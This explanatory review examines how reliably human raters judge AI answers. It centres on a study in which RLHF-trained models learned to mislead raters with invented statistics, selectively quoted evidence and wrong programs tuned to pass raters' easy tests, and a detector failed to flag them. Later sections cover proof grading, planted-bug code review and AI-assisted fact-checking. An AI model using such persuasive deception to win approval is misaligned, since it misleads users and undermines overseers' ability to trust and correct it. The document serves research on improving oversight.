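For each task, the researchers drew 250 questions and had raters judge the model's answers from before and after RLHF. Raters didn't know which version they were judging, and none saw the same question twice.

| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers raters approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
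| Change in answers that were correct | Little change | −1.8 points | Little change |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Each reading question has two options, so the model chose the same wrong option both times and only its argument changed. Under the task-specific reward, raters accepted 41% of these wrong answers before RLHF and 65% after it. This comes close to showing people the same false claim in two versions, which the experiment on assertive wording by Hosking and colleagues didn't do.

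Asking more raters would make things worse after RLHF. If every wrong answer were equally convincing and three raters judged each one independently, a majority would accept 37 of the 100 before RLHF and 72 after it. Voting helps only when each rater is more likely than not to catch the error, which would no longer be true after RLHF.

Before RLHF, the screened raters judged only 57% to 59% of the model's reading answers correctly, when guessing would give 50%. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, their accuracy fell to 41.5%, below chance.

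The figures also show where the extra approval came from. Approved answers are either right or wrong, and raters' errors are either wrong answers accepted or right answers rejected. Adding approval to the error rate therefore counts the accepted wrong answers twice and every right answer once, so

wrong answers accepted = (approval + error rate − correctness) / 2

with everything measured as a share of all answers. Under the general reward, Wen and colleagues report changes of +9.4, +7.4 and −1.8 points, so the share of wrong answers accepted rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points. Practically all of the 9.4-point gain in approval came from wrong answers. If correctness stayed level in the other two settings, the same is true of the programs, and under the task-specific reward raters accepted about 11 more wrong answers per hundred and about five fewer right ones.

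The error rate rose for 71% of the raters under the task-specific reward, 76% under the general one and 90% of the programmers, so a few gullible people can't account for the result. With only ten programmers, though, the last figure barely passes the usual test of statistical significance. Raters didn't try less hard either. Those on the reading task used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

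RLHF doesn't have to produce this effect. The researchers also trained models with actual correctness as the reward and repeated the human judgements on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less. On the reading task, the model got no reward for being persuasive, so its arguments were mostly unconvincing and raters often said they weren't sure.

### Invented statistics and programs that pass easy tests

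At 240 words a minute, reading a whole passage takes about 16 minutes. In three minutes a rater can read about a fifth of it, and less after reading the argument. Raters therefore had to use the argument to decide which parts of the passage to read, or judge the argument by how coherent it seemed.

One passage was about open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The question was what redirecting money towards them would do, and the right answer was that the publications could improve. The model argued that publishers would have more money, and after RLHF it supported this with a quotation claiming that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. Wen and colleagues class the statistics as invented, but a rater replied that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Even if the figure were real, it would concern the economy and not publishers'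 income, which a rater could have noticed without opening the passage.

Real quotations can also mislead raters. In one example, the models had to decide whether the Belphins, beings in a story, are robots or an alien race. The right answer is robots. The original model chose aliens and quoted a line about everybody being happy, which a rater pointed out did not support the answer. The trained model gave the same wrong answer but quoted a line about coming from beyond the stars, and a rater accepted it. Searching the passage for the quotation would only confirm that it was there. To refute the argument, a rater would have to find the parts of the story that the model left out.

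The original model also made mistakes that raters could catch without checking anything. Its arguments sometimes began in support of one option and ended in support of the other. After RLHF, they contradicted themselves less, so raters could no longer rely on this sign.

The same thing happened with programs. Raters often started by looking for code that would crash on unusual input, and the trained model wrote less of it. They also tried three to five simple tests. Wrong programs typically failed the first test before RLHF, but could pass all of them afterwards.

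One of the problems is to decide whether a cinema clerk who starts with an empty till can give change to everyone in a queue. Tickets cost 25 roubles, and each customer has a single note worth 25, 50 or 100. An invented wrong solution checks only that the till holds enough money in total. It gives the right result for queues of 25, 50; 25, 100; and 25, 25, 25, 100. But it outputs yes for 25, 25, 50, 50, 100, even though the clerk has only two 50-rouble notes by the last customer and can't make 75 in change. A rater would have to think about which notes were left to come up with that test.

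The trained model's actual solution to this problem was also wrong, but it passed all five tests that a rater wrote. For another problem, the model's program passed all four of a rater's tests, and the rater was 100% sure it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. If the rater's tests had been a random sample of the benchmark's, the program would have had about a 0.5% chance of passing all four (0.268^4 ≈ 0.005). The rater had tested only simple cases that the program could handle.

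After RLHF, the wrong programs were also harder to read. They had more tangled logic and fewer of the helper functions that let a reader check one step at a time. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied even more on their tests.

Software did no better than the raters at spotting the RLHF-trained model's flawed programs. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity while it writes. The detector was almost perfect on programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but not much better than guessing on those from the RLHF-trained model.

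### Critics find that the models never saw the evidence

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the reading result came from faults in the training code. They had meant to build on the experiment, but noticed that their copies of the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They found that the code cut each passage down to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from them. The reward model received none of the passage. A model trained this way can't learn to be right more often, and can earn a higher reward only by sounding right.

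Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and the general reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and told the model to reason before answering. With these changes, RLHF raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%.

They attributed the original problem entirely to the missing text, but one of their runs doesn't fit that explanation. When they kept the new model and instructions but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the change of model or instructions must have made some difference too.

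According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the flaws were part of the design, because real raters also work with limited information and can't check everything. This is partly persuasive, since a rater with three minutes sees only part of a passage. But the original paper presents the setup as standard practice and doesn't discuss the shortened passages. Also, few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it had no way to answer.

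The programming result looks more reliable because most problem descriptions reached the model whole and the reward came from running the program. However, the code cut off about a third of the descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense programs.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human judgements, so nobody knows how convincing their better-trained model's wrong answers would be, though there would certainly be fewer of them. Even if raters accepted 70% of wrong answers, they would accept only about 20 per 100 questions from a model that is wrong 28% of the time, compared with 35 from a model that is wrong half the time. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and they say models have already done so in products that learned from users' ratings.

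The criticism is mostly about how often RLHF produces misleading models. It doesn't change the finding that screened raters, who had a financial incentive to be accurate, accepted about two-thirds of the false answers that came with fluent arguments.

### Other reasons to be careful with the result

Results from small 2023 models may not apply to current models, which make fewer mistakes on questions like these and may also argue better. In *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), researchers told Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 to argue for wrong answers. The models lowered participants' accuracy by 15.1 and 17.5 points compared with a control group, even though participants earned less when they were wrong. This shows that larger models can mislead people when told to, but not that RLHF makes them do it.

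Time pressure is another possible explanation, and commercial raters often have as little time as these did. The experiment can't show how untimed raters would have done, because the raters who judged the final answers on the reading task had three minutes whichever reward the model was trained on. The false positive rate still rose from 41% to 65% with the task-specific reward, which came from people in an earlier study who had no time limit. That doesn't rule out time pressure, because the reward model never saw the passage and so could learn which arguments those people accepted but not what they had checked. Those people hadn't seen the whole story either, though they had other aids.

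Wen and colleagues add that they didn't compare more and less able raters, and that they asked only whether each answer was right. A more specific question might have helped, such as which sentence in the passage proved the argument. Raters would have found no such sentence for an invented quotation.

### Correcting people, warning them and showing them both sides

The most direct remedy would be to show raters a trained model's wrong arguments and explain how each one misleads. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether this lowers raters' false positive rate on new arguments. Three studies come close, but none used professional raters.

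Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded them 48% of the time if they never learned the right answers, and 21% of the time if they saw the right answer after each conversation. Without this feedback, people didn't learn to distrust it, and a chatbot that was always right persuaded them only 38% of the time.

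Feedback on gold questions could work the same way, and it would be cheap. But people in this experiment may have learned only to distrust one chatbot, which is easy when it is always wrong. A rater who applied that lesson to a model that is usually right would reject many good answers. Flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion, so the warnings about it in the Project Lily guides may help raters judge accuracy as well as manners.

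In the 2026 study *Train Yourself as an LLM*, people acted out the training of a language model, and afterwards AI systems were less likely to persuade them. The exercise also improved their knowledge of AI, but neither that knowledge nor their trust in AI explained the drop in persuasion. The study did not measure how well people told true claims from false ones.

A developer could also change what raters see. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems that few of them could solve. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five versions of the task. The column for wrong answers below is calculated from the accuracy and the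 share of right answers accepted.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument that it was right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

An argument for an answer made people more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Adding an argument against the answer reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 58% to 47%, but each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so the difference could be due to chance. Seeing both arguments also reduced the share of right answers accepted, from 75% to 68%, because a model can write a plausible argument against a correct answer too.

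## Raters checking mathematics, code and facts against known answers

Every question in Wen and colleagues' study had a known answer, so they could count the wrong answers that raters accepted. Other researchers have set up similar rating tasks in mathematics, programming and fact-checking. These studies often used better-qualified raters, allowed more time, and asked a narrower question than which answer is better. Raters missed far fewer errors in some of these tasks, but the studies usually changed several conditions at once, so working out why takes some care.

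### Marking a solution line by line

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI researchers had raters check a model's solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of difficult mathematics questions with known answers. Raters judged each step instead of scoring the whole solution.

One problem asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. If the numerator is x, then 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 14, so x is 14. Suppose a solution expands 2(3x − 7) to 6x − 7 and concludes that x is 7. The steps before that line are right, and the steps after it follow correctly from the mistake. Someone judging the solution's overall quality might well score it highly, but a rater who has to approve each line must check whether the expansion is correct.

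According to the paper's appendix, raters marked a step as positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct and easy to verify but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The main text describes neutral as a label for ambiguous steps, including subtly misleading ones, which would probably be negative under the appendix's definition. Raters could see the correct final answer, because it sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings. The researchers withheld worked solutions so that raters wouldn't favour one method.

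Before the main phase, raters took a qualification test of 30 gold questions and needed to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. For each question, the researchers had marked the steps that a rater could reasonably reject, and they checked whether raters rejected them. If every step had counted equally, a rater who approved everything would have come close to passing, because about 74% of the steps in the main phase were correct.

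The main phase had ten rounds, each with 10 to 20 more gold questions mixed into the work. The researchers removed raters whose results fell too far, and used the results to prepare teaching material on common mistakes.

They also chose solutions that were likely to contain persuasive errors. In each round, the model generated many solutions to every problem, and the researchers sent raters the ones that reached a wrong final answer but got the highest scores from the current reward model. They then retrained the reward model on the new labels and used it to choose the next round's solutions. In a smaller simulation, with a large reward model standing in for the raters, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them at random.

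The selection also made the raters' job easier in one respect. Only 13% of the solutions in the main phase reached the right answer, and raters could see that answer, so in most cases they knew there was a mistake and only had to find it. The raters that Wen and colleagues hired had to decide whether there was a mistake at all, which is closer to the position of someone who asks a chatbot a question.

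### How far to trust the step labels

Lightman and colleagues published about 800,000 step labels. Their account of the quality checks doesn't say how often two raters gave the same step the same label, so the best evidence of reliability is indirect. It comes from the reward model that learned from the labels, which estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the results:

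solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying five step scores of 0.95 gives a total score of 0.77. If one step falls to 0.2 and the other four stay at 0.95, the total drops to 0.16.

The researchers had this model pick the best of many solutions to each problem, then checked the final answer. Its choices were right on 78% of 500 problems it hadn't seen in training and on 73% of 234 questions from recent school exams and mathematics competitions. On the exam and competition questions, a reward model trained only on whether each solution's final answer was right scored 64%, and taking the most common answer scored 61%.

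This result would be very unlikely if the raters' labels were mostly noise. But the test doesn't show how many errors the raters missed, because the reward model started from GPT-4 and could already do a good deal of mathematics.

An earlier project, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), did check raters against one another. Raters compared a model's solution with a worked one and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was wrong or that someone would have to undo to reach the right answer. Two or more raters judged 20% of the solutions. The researchers dropped the work of raters with low agreement and the problems that raters had called ambiguous. This removed about 20% of the data, even though the problems were grade-school arithmetic.

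### Proofs, where a final answer isn't enough

Raters have to follow the whole argument of a proof because it has no final number to compare with an answer key. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 raters who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. In four weeks, the raters marked each of 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect and explained each verdict. The proofs came from models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

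The raters helped write the instructions, which specified how many small omissions a proof could have and still count as correct. In a pilot, four experienced raters judged about 300 proofs. The researchers had about 35% of these graded twice and revised the instructions where raters found them ambiguous. Raters could decline a proof that was outside their expertise or too convoluted. Google reportedly stopped letting Gemini's raters do this for specialist prompts. Raters in the proof study could also mark a verdict as uncertain, and did so for fewer than 3% of proofs.

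Two raters independently judged about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Raters called 43% of all the proofs correct, so chance agreement would be about 51%, and kappa is about 0.80. If each rater is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives an error rate of about 5% for each rater. But the coordinator who reviewed the disagreements found that most came from errors that one rater had overlooked, and so clearer instructions could not have prevented them. Suppose all of them did, and that 57% of the proofs were wrong. If f is the share of wrong proofs that a rater accepts, then

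0.57 × 2f(1 − f) = 0.096

and f is about 9%. This is far below the 65% that Wen and colleagues found, though their raters had three minutes and much less relevant expertise. The real figure for proofs may be higher, since two people who both miss a subtle gap count as agreeing.

After raters had judged several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues started giving them a list of possible problems in each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, without a verdict. Raters said the list made them faster and better at detecting errors. The researchers worried that it might sway raters, so they compared how often raters agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This is some evidence against bias, but it doesn't show whether the list made raters more accurate.

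People also overlook errors when they mark students' work. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on 87% of their marks for the quality of students' solutions. When they disagreed, it was often because one of them had missed an error.

Many teams now settle such cases by discussion. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts independently graded more than 40% of the solutions and discussed their reasons when they differed. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) did the same with all 48 solutions in a test of language models as graders. Discussion works well when one expert has seen an error and can point to it, but if both miss the error, their wrong grade becomes part of the answer key.

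A language model can sometimes expose such mistakes because it processes text differently from people. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with experts on 840 solutions. The grader's scores correlated well with the experts' scores, and it sometimes seemed to pick up details that people might overlook. But it also missed some high-level logical errors and marked down unusual but correct proofs, so the researchers recommend using it alongside people.

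Experts still seem better than models at judging how much an error matters. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers university-level proofs, an expert gave half marks to proofs that relied on a graph being connected (all in one piece) without stating this assumption. GPT-5.2 Pro identified the same gap. But model judges often gave generous partial credit even after finding a fatal flaw, while the experts consistently penalised circular reasoning and unstated assumptions.

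### Bugs planted in ChatGPT's code

Most faulty programs don't come with a list of their errors, so OpenAI paid raters to insert known bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), raters were asked to make the bugs subtle and to describe each one as if they had caught it while reviewing a colleague's code. They were also asked to check that a language model looking for errors missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

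Other raters from the same pool, which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, then reviewed the programs. Members of the pool reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each program, while the raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had ten minutes.

Even so, ChatGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than the raters did, and CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to criticise code, caught more still. Raters who compared the reviews without knowing who had written them preferred the models' reviews to people's more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues read some of the human reviews to find out why, and thought the main reason was that people made fewer comments. People also sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge a task needed, such as familiarity with a particular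 Python library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot.

In one published example of a bug that a review can miss, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called /safedir. Its function checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". A path such as /safedir-old/passwords.txt also begins that way, so the function would open a file it should refuse. CriticGPT spotted this, but it also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the task did not require writing to them.

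Critic models that made more claims caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms of this kind. People working alone raised the fewest false alarms and pointless objections. CriticGPT raised many more, though fewer than ChatGPT. Raters who edited CriticGPT's review raised more than people working alone but fewer than CriticGPT. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and their reviews were much more comprehensive than those of raters without help.

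The planted bugs were more serious and harder to find than those that raters had already caught in ChatGPT's ordinary training data. On the naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time, and preferred reviews by a rater working with CriticGPT to those by a rater working alone 60% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues also used CriticGPT to recheck ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, another rater reviewed both the answer and the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters saw "flawless" answers without a criticism, they gave only 6% a similarly low rating.

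The gap probably exaggerates how many errors the first raters missed. CriticGPT had picked out the suspicious answers, which may have been worse than the rest. The second raters may also have believed some false criticisms, since people in the experiment by Palod and colleagues rejected more correct answers when shown an argument against them.

Only one test of CriticGPT's predecessors directly measured whether help led raters to the right answer. Raters had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed all its tests and one that failed, without running the code. Criticism from an early model didn't help them significantly, and they chose the wrong program more often on harder problems. The researchers had needed many attempts to get the model to produce any correct solutions to such problems, and they suspect that a single attempt at criticism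 was too weak to find the flaws in the incorrect ones.

### Checking facts one sentence at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested several kinds of AI help for fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters could read the whole answer but judged only one sentence. In an answer about why some lakes are green, for example, they judged the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen "act as fertilizers for algae".

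Raters could search the web, and labeled each sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was. Jain and colleagues chose sentences over whole answers because reliable reference labels were easier to collect. The reference label for each sentence was the majority verdict of three people with special training in fact-checking. The labels therefore depend on agreement, but among people whose job was to look for evidence. The researchers checked some of the labels themselves and found them very accurate.

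The other raters came from Prolific and had no special skill in checking facts. They took a short tutorial and had to answer every question correctly in a comprehension quiz. Individually, they matched the reference label 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of about five or six of them reached 80.6% according to the main text, or 84.7% according to the appendix. An AI system that was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and searched the web before deciding reached 87.7%.

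The AI system also estimated its own confidence. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore used the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest, which raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues divided a pool of Prolific raters into ten groups to find out which kind of help worked best on the difficult sentences. One group got no help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI system's output. The table shows how often individual raters in three of the groups were right. The 45% figure is calculated from the other figures.

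| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71% | 61% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Search results and quotations from websites helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than if they had worked alone, even though they had seen several warnings that the information could be misleading.

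The harm would have been easy to overlook if the AI had usually been right. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 points on sentences where the AI was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong. Because the AI was right 60.5% of the time, they gained only about 2.5 points overall, which could be chance. If the AI were right 87.7% of the time and the effects stayed the same, raters would gain about 11 points, but a larger share of their remaining mistakes would be ones the AI also made.

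Showing raters one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't kept them from relying too much on the AI, but it also kept them from benefiting when the AI was right. They scored 64.9%, slightly below the group with no help, perhaps because they had twice as much to read as any other group and some gave up.

### Physicians applying written criteria

Expert raters can also disagree a lot about a narrow question if the criterion leaves room for judgement. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests how well models answer health questions. To check its automatic grader, physicians decided whether answers met written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, about the same as between physicians and the model that graded the answers.

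Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians. Each case combined a conversation, an answer and one criterion, and usually two physicians judged it. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians said the criterion was met 77% of the time, so two people judging at random in that proportion would agree on 65% of cases, which puts kappa a little under 0.4. The mathematicians who judged whole proofs agreed much more closely.

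Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. When the analysts left out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Firing or retraining outliers, as many rating projects do, would therefore have barely reduced disagreement here.

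Gaps and ambiguities in the question had a larger effect, more than doubling the odds that physicians would disagree. Suppose someone writes that their elderly mother has bumped her head but seems fine, and the chatbot suggests keeping an eye on her overnight. Whether this is safe depends partly on whether she takes blood thinners, which the message doesn't mention. One physician may assume she doesn't and accept the answer, while another may mark the chatbot down for not asking. Cases where medicine itself has no clear answer produced no more disagreement than cases without uncertainty.

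Even the gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so filling them wouldn't make physicians unanimous. The only answer key in the data is the physicians' own opinions, so nobody can use the data to measure how often a physician was wrong.

### Knowledge, time, tools and practice

These projects differ from ordinary chatbot rating in at least five ways, and few of the designs can say how much each difference matters.

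| Possible cause of better ratings | Closest comparison | Does it isolate the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Physicians judging inside and outside their likely specialty | No |
| A narrower question | The same raters judging one planted bug and overall quality | For agreement, not accuracy |
| More time | None with the same task and tools | No |
| Tools | Ten groups of fact-checkers with different AI help | Yes, for AI help |
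| Training or practice | One pool of fact-checkers, earlier and later | No |

Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when they judged questions in their own specialty. But they had to guess each physician's specialty from the questions that person had graded, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Lightman et al. and Dekoninck et al. screened or selected all their raters for mathematical ability and had no unscreened group for comparison. McAleese et al. gave lack of knowledge as only the second of three reasons their raters missed bugs, and they based this on reading reviews, not on testing the raters.

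The evidence for asking narrower questions is better. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more on whether a review mentioned a particular planted bug than on how good the review was or whether it contained pointless objections. The raters had a description of the bug, so they only had to recognise the error, which is much easier than finding it.

Asking raters a narrower question can also help the reward model, even if their answers are no more accurate. In a small-scale experiment, Lightman and colleagues used their large reward model in place of raters to label the same solutions both as a whole and step by step. Smaller reward models learned much more from the step labels. When a wrong solution gets only a single verdict, the model has to work out which of perhaps ten steps was wrong. By the same reasoning, step labels should help with the problem Hosking and colleagues found,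 that overall scores give factual errors little weight.

The effect of review time is hard to isolate. McAleese and colleagues' raters spent about 50 minutes on a program and could run it, while raters in the 20-minute test had a different task and couldn't run the code. The longer reviews still missed many planted bugs, so more time alone is evidently not enough, but the raters might have missed even more if they had hurried.

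Practice may have improved raters' accuracy in the DeepMind study. Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters for a later round, after many had gained experience with this task and with other teams' fact-checking work. Without AI help, individual accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 difficult sentences, it rose from 67.3% in the second round to 74.1%.

But the experiment had no group that went without practice, and weaker raters may have stopped signing up. Raters also slowed from 25 ratings an hour in the first round to about 13 in the last, although three of the four groups in the last round also had AI material to read. Some of their apparent skill may come from spending longer on each sentence.

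Search results and quotations no longer significantly affected the better raters' accuracy. Seeing everything the AI had produced, including its verdict and confidence, now reduced their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An assistant that helps new raters in testing could therefore make them less accurate once they are experienced.

Jain and colleagues isolated the effect of money by running groups with and without a bonus at the same time. Raters in the bonus group earned double their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their sentences right. Their accuracy on the difficult sentences was 68.9%, compared with 67.3% without the bonus, a difference that could be due to chance. They did better on sentences that the AI had got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but this difference was barely statistically significant. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, the bonus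 didn't stop them from repeating its mistakes.

The planted bugs would make it fairly easy to separate the effect of extra time from the effect of being able to run the code. A developer could randomly assign raters to spend 20 or 50 minutes on each program, and let half of each group run the code. Since the developer knows where each bug is, the only expert judgement needed would be to check whether each review found it. The developer could also include some programs without bugs to see whether the extra time led to more false alarms.
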